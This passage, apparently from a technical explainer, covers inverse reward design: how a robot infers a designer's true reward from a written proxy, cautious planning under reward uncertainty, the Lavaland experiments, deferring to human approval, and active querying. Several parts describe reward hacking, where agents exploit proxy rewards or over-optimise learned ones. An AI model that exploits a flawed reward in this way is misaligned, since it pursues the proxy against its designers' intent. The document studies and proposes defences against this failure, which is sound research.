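The evidence against w₃ comes entirely from the normalising constant, which is about 0.172 for w₃ and 0.039 for w₁ and w₂. The constant is larger for w₃ because route B would be very attractive if w₃ were true. Alice's reward avoids B, so it would have been a poor choice in that case.

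The constant also prevents Rob from favouring a candidate just because it makes every route look good. Suppose each route now begins with the same three steps across a lawn. This lowers every total by 9 points under w₁ and by 3 points under w₃. The lawn doesn't affect Alice's choice, because she can't avoid it. But without Z(w), Rob would judge w₃ about 400 times as likely as w₁.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that IRD never makes this mistake, because the posterior stays the same if the feature counts of every trajectory shift by the same amounts. The shift adds the same number to every trajectory's total under a given proxy, so the robot behaves the same way. It also multiplies the numerator and every term of Z(w) by the same factor, which cancels.

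It follows that Rob can learn about lava from Alice's reward only if routes in the training environment differ in how much lava they cross. If every route crossed exactly one step of lava, the posterior would be the same as if there were none, and Rob could not infer from her reward whether she minds lava, even if she had watched it drive through lava all day.

### Why it is expensive

To compute Z(w), the robot has to work out what it would do under every proxy the designer could have written, which means solving a separate planning problem for each. This is easy with three proxies and two routes. But if a reward has ten features, each with ten possible weights, there are ten billion proxies. At a hundredth of a second each, planning for all of them would take more than three years.

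Bayesian calculations often involve a sum that is too large to compute. The standard way around this is to use a sampler, like the one Ramachandran and Amir used, that moves between candidates by comparing how probable they are. Any constant that all the candidates share cancels in the comparison, including the total that makes the posterior add up to 1. Mindermann and colleagues note that this total also needs no extra planning. But Z(w) does not cancel, because it is different for each candidate.

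Statisticians call such problems doubly intractable. Murray, Ghahramani and MacKay (2006), in *MCMC for doubly-intractable distributions*, explain that standard sampling methods do not apply to them. They describe samplers that avoid computing the constant by drawing exact samples from the model, which also takes a lot of computation. Researchers are still working on the difficulty, and *Exact and Approximate MCMC for Doubly-intractable Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2025) addresses it for networks of interdependent variables.

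### Sampling the proxies she could have written

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose two approximations. The first replaces the full set of proxies with a random sample w₀, w₁, and so on up to N of them, and adds the candidate under consideration:

Ẑ(w) = exp(β w · μ(w)) + Σ exp(β w · μ(wᵢ))

The sum runs over the sampled proxies. The first term represents a designer who writes down the true reward. One version of the paper prints this term without its exponential, but the formula is consistent only with the exponential included.

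Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in practice that including this term helped, and the small example suggests why. Suppose the only proxy Rob samples is Alice's own reward, (−1, −3, 0), which leads to route A. Without this term, Rob would never consider route B, so the approximate constant would be e⁻⁴ for every candidate and the posterior would stay at one third each. With the term, Rob also works out that it would take route B if Alice had written (−1, −1, 0). The posteriors are then 0.447, 0.447 and 0.107, very close to the exact 0.449, 0.449 and 0.102.

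A perfect planner does best under the true reward by optimising it directly, so the first term is always at least as large as any other. Leaving it out can make Ẑ(w) far too small for a candidate whose best behaviour the sample has missed. The robot would then overestimate how likely the designer was to write her proxy if that candidate were the true reward.

The robot can also reuse most of its planning. A sampled proxy leads to the same behaviour whichever candidate is true, so Mindermann and colleagues compute each proxy's trajectories once, store them and use them to evaluate every candidate. Only the first term needs a new plan for each candidate. Ratner and colleagues use a simpler estimate that omits this term and averages over randomly drawn proxies whose weights all lie between 0 and 1.

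Sampling still requires someone to decide which proxies the designer might have written. In the example, two of the three proxies lead to route A, so even a careless Alice would probably have written a reward that leads there. This makes her choice weaker evidence against w₃ than if the proxies were split evenly between the two routes.

### Treating the reward as imagined demonstrations

The second approximation avoids that decision by comparing the behaviour with other trajectories, instead of with the results of other proxies:

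Z(w) = (Σ exp(w · φ(ξ)))^β

Here the sum runs over every trajectory ξ that is possible in the training environment, and φ(ξ) is its feature counts. This is the constant from maximum entropy IRL, raised to the power β. The procedure has three steps:

1. Plan with the written proxy in the training environment.
2. Record the average feature counts of the resulting behaviour.
3. Run maximum entropy IRL as if the designer had given β demonstrations with those counts.

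The robot no longer has to plan for the proxies that the designer rejected. The more it trusts her, the more demonstrations it imagines.

At β = 1, Alice's reward counts as one trip along route A, so the posteriors are the same as when Rob watched her make that trip. At β = 10, they are the same as after ten trips.

At β = 1, the approximation gives w₃ a probability of 0.063, while the exact calculation gives 0.102. The approximation counts each route once, but the exact calculation counts route A twice because two proxies lead to it. If Alice could have written two proxies that led to each route, the two methods would agree exactly in this example. In general they can differ, because a robot may have many possible trajectories that no plausible proxy would produce.

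The approximation has the same invariance to shifted feature counts. It also makes the link to IRL explicit, since the robot treats a written reward as a description of good behaviour in the training environment. IRD therefore inherits the blind spot about lava from the earlier example, because neither the reward nor the demonstration it stands for involves any lava.

### Reading a reward like a sentence

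People make similar inferences when they interpret language. If someone says that some of the apples are red, listeners usually conclude that not all of them are, although the sentence would still be true if they were. A speaker who meant "all" would normally have said so. Linguists call this pragmatic interpretation, and it depends on what else the speaker could have said. Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013) modelled it by assuming that speakers choose their words approximately optimally and that listeners use Bayes' rule to infer the meaning from the words. In two experiments, the model's predictions fitted people's judgements well.

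In an example from *The Rational Speech Act Framework* (Degen, 2023), Alex has eaten between zero and four of four cookies, with each number equally likely. The speaker can say that Alex ate none, some or all of them. A literal listener who hears "some" gives a probability of 0.25 to each number from one to four. A speaker who knows that Alex ate all four is therefore better off saying "all", which leaves that listener in no doubt. In Degen's basic model, she says "all" with a probability of 0.8 and "some" with a probability of 0.2. If Alex ate between one and three, "some" is her only true option. A pragmatic listener who hears "some" takes this into account and gives four cookies a probability of about 0.06, compared with the literal listener's 0.25.

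Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe IRD as the same kind of reasoning applied to rewards:

| Language | Reward design |
|---|---|
| Speaker | Designer |
| What she means | True reward |
| What she says | Proxy reward |
| Other things she could have said | Other proxies she could have written |
| Literal listener | Robot that optimises the proxy as written |
| Pragmatic listener | Robot that infers the true reward |

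The comparison helps to explain why an omission is only sometimes evidence. A speaker who knew that Alex ate all the cookies would have gained by saying "all", so it is informative that she didn't. Alice would have gained nothing in the training environment by penalising lava, so we can't infer her view of lava from the missing penalty.

The two kinds of model also share a computational problem. In *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels*, Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz (2024) identify the sum over all possible messages as the step that takes the most computation in this reasoning. Their simulated speakers used messages of one or two words, which kept the sum small, but in many real uses of language the set of possible messages is infinite.

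Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, took the comparison further by modelling speakers who try to help a listener act well. In their example, a mushroom expert advising a beginner can give an instruction, such as which mushroom to pick, or a description, such as how good or bad it is for a mushroom to have spots. She may care only about the patch in front of them or also about later trips. If she cares only about this patch and the listener knows it, inferring the true reward from her words is equivalent to IRD.

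In simulations by Sumers and colleagues, speakers who focused on the present patch often gave instructions or exaggerated descriptions, while those thinking further ahead gave truthful descriptions useful elsewhere. The listener therefore has to know how far ahead the speaker is looking. A listener that wrongly assumed the speaker was thinking of future patches did worse than one that took the speaker's words literally. Sumers and colleagues reduced this risk by having the listener infer both the rewards and how far ahead the speaker was looking.

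IRD assumes that Alice cared only about the training environment, where her −5 for lava made no difference. If she was also thinking about gardens that Rob had yet to see, she meant the −5 as a warning about them, and Rob should give it some weight. But if Rob assumes that she was thinking ahead when she was not, it will treat a zero she gave lava by accident as permission to cross it.

A follow-up experiment in *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022) tested these ideas with 99 people. Almost all used both instructions and descriptions, and they preferred descriptions when the listener would face later choices. Listeners that reasoned about the speaker's intentions did significantly better than a literal one, and the listener that also inferred how far ahead the speaker was looking did best. Participants also regularly chose a true statement over one that would have earned the listener more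 reward. If people who write rewards are similarly truthful, their numbers contain information that IRD ignores.

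## How should a robot act when it is unsure of its reward?

Given Alice's reward, Rob has three candidates for the true one: w₁ and w₂, each with probability 0.449, and w₃, with probability 0.102. Only w₂ penalises lava. Rob now enters a garden with lava, where two routes lead to the target. The shortcut has one step on dirt and one on lava, so its counts of dirt, grass and lava are (1, 0, 1). The detour has five steps on dirt, so its counts are (5, 0, 0).

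| Route | Total under w₁ | Total under w₂ | Total under w₃ | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | −1 | −6 | −1 | −3.2 | −6 |
| Detour | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |

A literal robot, which optimises w₁ as Alice wrote it, takes the shortcut. A robot that maximises the average over the candidates also takes the shortcut, because it averages −3.2 and the detour averages −5. A robot that compares the worst result of each route takes the detour. The last two robots have the same posterior and differ only in how they choose.

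### Averaging removes the uncertainty

Ramachandran and Amir showed that maximising the average is equivalent to planning with the average weights, which are now about −1 for dirt, −2.8 for grass and −2.2 for lava. An averaging robot therefore behaves exactly like one that is certain it loses 2.2 points for each step on lava, although none of the candidates has that weight. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues rejected this rule because it ignores the uncertainty that inverse reward design (IRD) takes so much work to compute.

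An averaging robot can still be careful. If w₂ gave lava a weight of −9 instead of −5, the shortcut's average would drop just below −5 and Rob would take the detour. But that weight comes entirely from the prior, so the robot's caution depends on someone's earlier guess about how bad an unknown hazard might be.

### Planning for the worst candidate

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead drew a sample of weights from the posterior and had the robot choose the trajectory with the best worst case. They tried two versions. One looks for the worst weights for the trajectory as a whole:

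choose ξ to maximise min over w of w · φ(ξ)

The other looks for the worst weights separately at each time step and adds up the results:

choose ξ to maximise Σₜ min over w of w · φ(sₜ)

Both versions choose the detour here, because no candidate gives any kind of ground a lower weight than w₂ does. They can differ when one candidate gives grass its lowest weight and another does so for lava. Suppose the sample contains (−1, −3, 0) and (−1, −1, −5), and a route has two steps on grass and one on lava. The route totals −6 under the first set of weights and −7 under the second, so the whole-trajectory version scores it −7. The step-by-step version uses the lowest weight at each step and scores it −3 − 3 − 5 = −11. If the alternative is a nine-step dirt path, which scores −9 in both versions, the robot crosses the grass and lava under the whole-trajectory version but takes the path under the step-by-step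 version.

The step-by-step version can be more pessimistic than any single candidate reward function, but it is easier to use because it gives each state one number, which an ordinary planner can handle. The other version needs a special method because its totals can't be split into a separate number for each state.

It also works better with a small sample. Suppose a map has ten unfamiliar kinds of ground, each independently harmful in half of the posterior. If we draw 20 samples, each kind will almost certainly have a harmful weight in at least one of them, but the chance that at least one sample has harmful weights for all ten kinds is about 2 per cent.

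The sample size also affects how cautious the robot is. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the worst case in a limited sample corresponds roughly to a low percentile of the posterior. With five samples, Rob has a 5 per cent chance of never drawing w₂, in which case it takes the shortcut.

### What counts as zero?

Comparing worst cases creates a problem that averaging does not have. The IRD posterior does not change when the feature counts of all trajectories shift equally, so each candidate reward function determines only the differences in reward between trajectories, and its zero point is arbitrary.

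If an engineer measures everything relative to the shortcut, the shortcut's counts become (0, 0, 0) and the detour's become (4, 0, −1). The shortcut now scores 0 under every candidate, while the detour scores +1 under w₂ and −4 under the other two. The detour's worst case is therefore −4, so a robot that chooses the option with the best worst case drives across the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that whichever of two options the engineer sets to zero will win unless the other beats it under every candidate.

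To prevent this, the robot subtracts a reference value from each candidate's total before looking for the worst. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points:

- **The starting state.** It has a value of zero under every candidate, so a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is.
- **The training behaviour.** Each candidate's reference value is its total for the average feature counts from training, so an uncertain robot tries to match what it did there. For Rob, that means four steps on dirt.
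- **The other available trajectories.** The reference value is log Σ exp(w · φ(ξ)), the logarithm of the constant from maximum entropy IRL. It measures how much reward is on offer under that candidate, so a trajectory scores well if it compares well with the alternatives.

| Reference point | Worst case for the shortcut | Worst case for the detour | Rob's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | −6 | −5 | Detour |
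| Training behaviour | −2 | −1 | Detour |
| Other trajectories | −1.3 | −4.0 | Shortcut |

The third reference point reverses the choice because the detour scores four points less than the shortcut if lava is harmless, while the shortcut scores only one point less than the detour if w₂ is correct. Rob would also take the shortcut under the rule from Lazzati and Metelli, which minimises the largest possible loss, for the same reason. If w₂ gave lava a weight of −100 and Rob had to commit to one route, he would take the detour under all these rules.

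Before their main experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared all six combinations of version and reference point. Taking the worst case at each time step made the biggest difference, and the training behaviour was the best reference point. They suspect this reference point did well because the test maps resembled the training maps, so the robot could usually find a familiar kind of route. The robot may not find one in a very different place.

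### The Lavaland experiments

The main experiment used Lavaland, a simulated grid in which the robot moves in four directions. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, with no lava. The test maps were 5 per cent lava, 66.5 per cent dirt and 28.5 per cent grass. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested four conditions:

| Condition | What the robot observes | How a literal robot goes wrong |
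|---|---|---|
| Side effects | A separate indicator for each kind of ground, including lava | The proxy's weight for lava is arbitrary |
| Reward hacking | Readings from two sensors that always agree in training | Lava looks like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers for each cell | A reward fitted to dirt, grass and the target gives lava an arbitrary value |
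| Classifier outputs | The same 50 numbers, which a classifier sorts into dirt, grass or target | The classifier may label lava as the target |

In the first two conditions, the researchers chose the proxy weights at random. In the other two, the intended proxy gave 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. For raw observations, they fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of these kinds of ground. They then measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava.

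A robot that ignores lava will often run into it. If each cell had an independent 5 per cent chance of being lava, a ten-step route would cross lava about 40 per cent of the time. The actual figure would probably be lower, because the maps tended to group similar cells together.

Robots that used IRD and planned for the worst case hit lava much less often than robots that took their reward literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed these rates in bar charts without printing the values. The charts' scales end at 40 per cent for the first two conditions and 80 per cent for the other two. Hadfield-Menell's lecture slides from May 2017 show earlier results, which range from 1 to 68 per cent across methods and conditions.

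The raw-observation result is the most interesting because the robot avoided lava without having a category for it. To see how this can work, suppose a simpler robot measures only brightness and heat. Dirt, grass and the target differ in brightness but are all cold, so the weight for heat made no difference in training, and the posterior includes both large positive and large negative values for it. Lava is hot, so at least one sampled reward will probably give it a very low score, and the cautious robot will go around it.

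Every method did much worse with classifier outputs. The classifier must label each lava cell as dirt, grass or target, and a single cell labelled as the target can attract a robot that takes its reward literally. If each lava cell independently had a one-in-ten chance of being labelled as the target and the map had 20 of them, the chance of at least one false target would be 88 per cent.

The classifier also made IRD's inference harder. The proxy depended on labels, which are not a linear function of the 50 numbers, but the candidate rewards were still linear in those numbers. The robot had to find a linear reward that reproduced the behaviour and work out which of its weights were uncertain. With raw observations, the proxy was already linear, so finding such a reward was much easier.

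These results show that the method can work, but they are weak evidence about real robots. No human designer took part, and the researchers had chosen the planning method using the first two conditions. The researchers also measured only contact with lava. A robot that never left the starting cell would have scored perfectly, so the experiment could not show how much useful work the caution prevented.

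### The pot of gold

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raised the main objection to their own planner, which is that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. Suppose something new beside the path is worth 20 points under 99 per cent of the posterior and −5 under the rest. On average it is worth almost 20 points, but a worst-case planner will avoid it if its sample includes a −5.

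The objection is especially serious in an open world, where new things are common and most are harmless. A household robot that treated every new doormat as possible lava would soon be useless. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, give the example of a robot that avoids a patch of red flooring in case it is lava. They also point out that a self-driving car that planned only for unlikely disasters might never merge onto a busy motorway. Stopping can also be dangerous, for example when a car stops in the middle of a motorway because it sees something strange.

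The best defence of worst-case planning is that the robot may have no good probabilities to use instead. The 99 per cent in the example needs some basis. If the feature never affected behaviour in training, IRD leaves its prior unchanged, so averaging over the posterior mostly means averaging over guesses. Lazzati and Metelli likewise chose a worst-case rule because their robot can determine which rewards fit the evidence but not how likely each one is.

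### Limiting impact

A designer can also protect things that the reward omits by penalising the robot for changing its surroundings. In the tea example, breaking the vase would incur a large penalty, so the robot would take the two extra steps round the table. This method doesn't require anyone to mention the vase or compute a posterior.

But the designer would still have to decide what counts as a change and how much it matters. Delivering tea also changes the house, so this penalty is as hard to set as the one for coming close to people. It also matters what the robot compares the room with, as Amodei and his co-authors explained in 2016. If the robot compares the room with how it looked at the start, it has a reason to undo changes other people make, such as the woman moving her book. Comparing the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing avoids this, but the robot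 must then predict what everyone else would have done.

Worst-case planning can produce an impact penalty without anyone writing one. Suppose the posterior includes weights of +5 and −5 for an untested feature, and the starting state counts as zero. If the robot changes the feature by x, the worst case is the lower of 5x and −5x, which is −5|x|. The worst-case reward therefore falls by 5 points per unit of change in either direction.

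IRD is more selective than a general impact penalty. If the designer's tests showed that moving a teacup is good, the robot can move it freely and will be cautious only about features the tests left open. This caution also explains why the robot avoids the pot of gold, since a large change in an untested feature looks bad to it even if the change is an improvement. Hadfield-Menell describes combining IRD with cautious planning as a workable way to avoid impact, but his evidence for this is the Lavaland experiment.

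### Less extreme caution

Brown and colleagues propose a compromise between the average and the worst case. They use conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average result over the worst part of the posterior, such as the worst 10 per cent. The robot maximises

λ × average reward + (1 − λ) × CVaR

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. At 1 the robot cares only about the average, and at 0 only about the bad cases. Their method can use a posterior from either demonstrations or IRD.

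For Rob's shortcut, the worst 10 per cent of the posterior consists entirely of w₂, so the CVaR is −6. Rob takes the shortcut if λ is above about 0.36 and the detour if λ is lower. If w₂ had a probability of only 1 per cent, the CVaR would be 0.1 × (−6) + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.5, and Rob would take the shortcut for any λ. The same calculation gives the probable pot of gold a CVaR of 17.5, so Rob would collect it.

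A robot that looks only at the fifth percentile, a measure known as value at risk, ignores any outcome with a probability below 5 per cent, however bad it is. CVaR includes these outcomes in its average. CVaR is also much easier to optimise than value at risk, and Brown and colleagues show that linear programming can find the best policy efficiently.

The designer still has to choose λ and the size of the bad part, but these two numbers may be easier to judge than a weight for every possible hazard. Brown and colleagues compare a car that sees an unknown object on the road with a vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern. Most people could tell that the car should be more careful, even without knowing what either robot had found.

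Brown and colleagues also consider a version that measures each policy against the demonstrator's performance, much as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used training behaviour as a reference point. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) explains that the robot then imitates the demonstrator where it is unsure what matters, but can do better than the demonstrator where it is confident that something is good or bad.

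### Caution on vehicles and with learned rewards

Off-road vehicles face a problem close to Rob's. *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2021) combines averaging and worst-case planning one feature at a time. The robot learns a posterior over terrain weights from demonstrations and measures how uncertain each weight is. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the robot uses the lowest possible weight. Otherwise, it uses the average. With this method, Rob would use about −2.8 for grass and −5 for lava, so it would take the detour.

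This produces a single reward before deployment, so the robot doesn't have to plan with several rewards while driving. In a simulated village, the robot avoided dangerous terrain completely in two of three test scenarios and took less risk than related methods in all three. However, the method still treats an unfamiliar road as the worst possible terrain, even if the road is excellent.

CVaR has since become common in this field. *ProTrav* (2026) describes several planners that use it when it is uncertain how easily a vehicle can cross the ground. *TravSUITE* (2026) combines it with inverse reinforcement learning and tests it on a full-scale all-terrain vehicle, over a snowy course of about 1.4 kilometres with trails, vegetation and man-made obstacles. An onboard laptop updated the map and terrain estimates about five times a second, so this kind of planning is fast enough for a real vehicle.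 But much of the uncertainty in off-road driving concerns physical facts, such as how much the wheels will slip, rather than what people want, such as whether a robot's owner minds tyre tracks in a flower bed.

Uncertainty about what people want matters more the harder a robot searches for actions that score well on a learned reward. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, tested planners that try many actions and score them with a reward learned from human preferences. In simulated tasks, searching harder reduced the true reward by up to 76 per cent, even though the learned reward matched 75 to 97 per cent of preference labels not used in training. When the labels came from people, one planner never opened the drawer it was meant to open in 20 runs, while the policy it started from, which only imitated demonstrations, succeeded in all ten of its runs.

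Their remedy keeps the planner closer to the imitating policy when the reward model's errors vary more across the proposed actions. They proved that this is the best choice in the worst case, and that no improvement can be guaranteed once the errors vary more than the scores. It was the safest remedy they tested, but on the drawer task and one other, the robot earned only 86 to 94 per cent of the imitating policy's reward, so it would have done better not to search at all.

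Other researchers build caution into training. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against a set of plausible rewards, each sufficiently correlated with the true one. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) takes a milder approach and makes the robot learn less from experiences where the reward is likely to be wrong.

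All these methods need a good estimate of the uncertainty, which is harder to get for more capable systems. Hadfield-Menell told Filan (2021) that the inference methods of the time could not track the kinds of uncertainty that matter for truly advanced AI.

### Leaving the decision to someone else

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key to solving the pot-of-gold problem. A cautious robot that can ask does not have to give up the gold permanently. A robot that averages, by contrast, acts as if it will learn nothing more about its objective.

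In his 2021 thesis, Hadfield-Menell analyses a robot that can take an action at once, propose it and wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. If the person always decides correctly and waiting itself loses no reward, waiting is never worse than the other two options. Waiting is better than both if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

Rob's choice shows how much waiting for Alice can be worth. Compared with the detour, the shortcut gains 4 points under w₁ and w₃ and loses 1 under w₂, an average gain of about 1.8. If Alice decides and is always right, Rob gains 4 points when the shortcut is better and loses nothing otherwise, an average gain of 2.2. Her decision is therefore worth about 0.45 points, less than half a step on dirt. If w₂ gave lava a weight of −100, Rob would take the detour when deciding alone, and Alice's decision would be worth the full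 2.2 points.

The benefit of deferring to a person depends on that person's judgement. Hadfield-Menell gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the child an off switch, because it is fairly sure what it should do and the child is likely to choose badly. A robot that is completely certain about its reward has no reason to defer to anyone who might make a mistake, even if its certainty is misplaced.

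A robot can sometimes learn more from a small experiment. *Open-World Law-to-Action* (2026) describes a robot that handles parts with hidden physical properties, such as a control that clicks into one of several positions. If the robot aimed for the average of the possible positions, it would leave the control between two clicks, which is certainly wrong. The robot first considers a brief experiment, such as a sweep towards the end stop, and runs it only if the extra chance of success outweighs the time and risk. This approach suits a stiff control better than lava, where the first experiment could destroy the robot. Such experiments show how objects behave, but that may not be enough to determine what a person wants.

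*Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) lets a robot choose between asking about a person's preferences and asking for the person's help. Lazzati and Metelli's measure of uninformativeness can help decide when the robot needs to ask. If the measure exceeds the loss that the designer will accept, the robot needs more feedback before it acts. For the two routes in Rob's garden, the measure is 1 point if Rob must commit to one of them. With a lava weight of −100 in w₂, it rises to 4 points, which Rob would lose by taking a detour that may be unnecessary.

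## How can the robot get more evidence from its designer?

Rob had to be cautious about lava because Alice had given it only one reward, which she had tested in a garden without lava. With more evidence from her, Rob could be less cautious. The simplest way for Alice to provide it is to write more than one reward.

### One reward for each environment

Designers who want a robot to work in several environments usually write one reward and test it in all of them. Changing a weight to correct the robot's behaviour in one environment often spoils it in another. Ratner and colleagues instead let the designer write a separate reward for each environment. Each reward only has to produce good behaviour there, and the rewards may contradict each other.

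The robot applies the observation model from inverse reward design (IRD) to each reward and multiplies the results:

P(w | all the proxies) ∝ P(w̃₁ | w, M₁) × P(w̃₂ | w, M₂) × … × P(w)

Here w̃₁ is the reward the designer wrote for the first environment, M₁, and so on.

Suppose Alice designs for two gardens. The first has route A, with four steps on dirt, and route B, with two steps on grass. She writes w₁, as before. The second has route A and route C, which has two steps on dirt and one on lava. Rob crosses the lava under w₁, so for this garden she writes w₂. With β = 1, a perfect planner and the same three possible proxies, Rob calculates:

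| True reward | Chance of writing w₁ for the first garden | Chance of writing w₂ for the second | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ (lava harmless) | 0.468 | 0.063 | 0.030 | 0.064 |
| w₂ (lava costs 5) | 0.468 | 0.909 | 0.426 | 0.921 |
| w₃ (grass as good as dirt) | 0.107 | 0.063 | 0.007 | 0.015 |

Alice's two rewards give lava different weights, 0 and −5, but w₂ explains both choices well. In the garden with the shortcut and the detour, the shortcut now averages about −5.6 and the detour −5. A robot that maximises the average would therefore take the detour, so Rob no longer needs worst-case planning to avoid the lava.

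Multiplying the probabilities assumes that Alice designs each reward from scratch. If she copies the first reward into the second garden and overlooks the same bad behaviour twice, Rob will count one mistake as two separate pieces of evidence.

Ratner and colleagues tested the method with 30 people recruited online. Each participant used sliders to set the reward weights for five small grid maps, first with a separate reward for each map and then with one reward for all five. On average, participants rated separate rewards 5.49 for ease of use and a single reward 2.35. In a second study, 60 people set four weights for a simulated seven-jointed arm, covering its distance from a person's head, the person's torso, a table and a vase on the table. On average across the studies, writing separate rewards took 51.4 per cent less time and led to 69.8 per cent less regret in new environments.

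Some of this gain could have come from treating rewards as evidence rather than from writing them separately. To check, the researchers also applied IRD to the single rewards. This lowered regret, but separate rewards still did better.

The researchers showed participants the trajectory that the true reward would produce and asked them to find reward weights that reproduced it. This gave everyone the same goal, but it meant the studies measured only how well people can turn known behaviour into weights. An engineer would also have to work out what the robot should do.

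### When does splitting the job help?

In a follow-up experiment, Ratner and colleagues varied how many of five kinds of terrain appeared on each map. Designing a separate reward for each map helped most when each had three or four kinds, because people had fewer weights to balance at a time and the robot combined the resulting rewards. With only two kinds, people had a single trade-off to settle, which was easy whether they designed separate rewards or one for all the maps. With all five, they had to balance every weight on each map, just as they would for a single reward.

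The maps also need to have some terrain types in common. If one map has only dirt and grass and another has only gravel and lava, the robot can't learn from the designer's rewards how she would trade off grass against lava.

Another experiment showed that easy environments are less informative. If many settings of the sliders produce the right path, a designer soon finds one, but the robot learns little about which setting is closest to the truth. When few settings worked, people's rewards led to lower regret on new maps, but writing separate rewards no longer reduced regret significantly. Separate rewards led to lower regret with three to nine maps, but saved a significant amount of time only with five.

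The same idea works with demonstrations. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a method that learns one reward from expert behaviour in several environments, while training a separate policy in each. The shared reward can depend only on the robot's state, because the same action may have different effects in different environments.

### Choosing between candidate rewards

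A designer's chosen reward reveals little about how she would rank the rewards she didn't choose. Mindermann and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that books flights. Alice prefers cheap flights, but would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. In the training environment, her best option is a $7 nonstop flight. She first gives price a weight of −1, and the assistant picks a $6 flight with a stop. When she adds a weight of −5 for stops, the assistant picks the $7 flight. She thinks she has finished, but she has forgotten about overnight flights.

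The following flights fit the example:

| Flight | Stops | Overnight? | Score under Alice's true reward | Score under the reward she wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 1 | Yes | −6 − 5 − 3 = −14 | −11 |
| $7 | 0 | Yes | −7 − 3 = −10 | −7 |
| $8 | 1 | No | −8 − 5 = −13 | −13 |

The $7 flight scores highest with or without a penalty for flying overnight, so Alice's reward gives almost no evidence about the penalty. If she next has to choose between a $5 overnight flight and a $7 daytime one, both nonstop, the assistant will book the overnight flight, even though the daytime flight scores one point higher under her true reward.

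In active inverse reward design, proposed by Mindermann and colleagues, the robot offers Alice a small set of rewards and asks which is best. It might offer one based only on price, which would lead it to choose the $6 flight, and another based only on whether a flight is overnight, which would lead it to choose the $8 flight. Neither reward leads to the flight she wants. But she prefers the $8 flight to the $6 one, and both have one stop, so the robot can infer that she would pay more than $2 to avoid flying overnight. That is enough for the robot to choose correctly between the next two flights.

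With three flights, a question about the best one has three possible answers, but there are six ways to rank all three. With ten flights, there are 10 possible answers and 3,628,800 rankings. The robot can gradually learn the whole ranking by asking the designer to compare two options at a time. Knowing the ranking helps in new environments, where the best option from training may not be available.

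### Which question is most informative?

The robot chooses its questions by expected information gain. It measures uncertainty by entropy, in bits: a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. The gain from a question is

gain = H(answer) − average H(answer, given the true reward)

The first term measures how unsure the robot is of Alice's answer. The second measures how unsure it would be even if it knew her true reward, since she sometimes answers inconsistently. If Alice is indifferent between two options whatever her true reward is, her answer is unpredictable but uninformative, so the second term cancels the first and the gain is zero.

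Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that Alice has no overnight penalty or one worth $3, and it assumes β = 1. It could ask her to choose between rewards that lead to different flights:

| Flights the rewards lead to | Chance of the more expensive flight with no penalty | Chance with a $3 penalty | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 or $7 | 98% | 98% | 0 bits |
| $6 or $8 | 12% | 73% | 0.30 bits |

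The first question is useless for this purpose because both flights are overnight. If Alice answers the second question by choosing the $8 flight, the probability of the penalty rises from 0.5 to 0.86. Asking her to choose among rewards for all three flights would provide only about 0.02 bits of information, because she would nearly always choose the $7 one.

There are about 75 million ways to choose five rewards from a pool of 100, so searching every possible question would take too long. Mindermann and colleagues instead build each question one reward at a time, always adding the reward that increases the gain most, which takes at most about 500 evaluations. In their tests, this worked as well as picking the best of 10,000 random questions.

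In a second type of question, the designer sets one or a few weights while the robot fixes the others. Alice could move a slider for the overnight penalty and watch which flight the assistant picks. The robot chooses which weights she sets and the values of the others to make her answer as informative as possible.

Mindermann and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. In one, the robot chose among 100 flights with 20 features each. In the other, it moved around a grid of 100 squares towards "hot" objects and away from "cold" ones. After as few as five questions, small sets of rewards, even randomly chosen ones, led to lower regret in new environments than repeated use of ordinary IRD. Large sets did better on the first question because they quickly revealed the best training behaviour. After that, the robot learned more by comparing the alternatives. Choosing questions by information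 gain improved the results further.

The robot could also learn a complex reward by asking about simple ones. In simulation, the designer's true reward had hundreds of interactions between features, but she could choose only among linear rewards. The method still worked well if the robot's candidate rewards included interactions. If the robot wrongly assumed that the true reward was linear, it became confident but performed badly.

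All the answers came from a program that used the same model of human choice as the robot, with the same β. Real people may find it hard to compare two rewards that both produce strange behaviour. Like IRD, the questions also provide no evidence about features that are absent from the training environment.

### Asking the same question in many places

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) addresses this limitation by batching the environments that the robot meets after deployment. The robot chooses one set of rewards for the whole batch, and the designer picks the best reward from that set for each environment. The robot updates its posterior after every answer and carries it over to the next batch. Meanwhile, it acts cautiously, either by planning for the worst reward in a sample or by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from the average reward.

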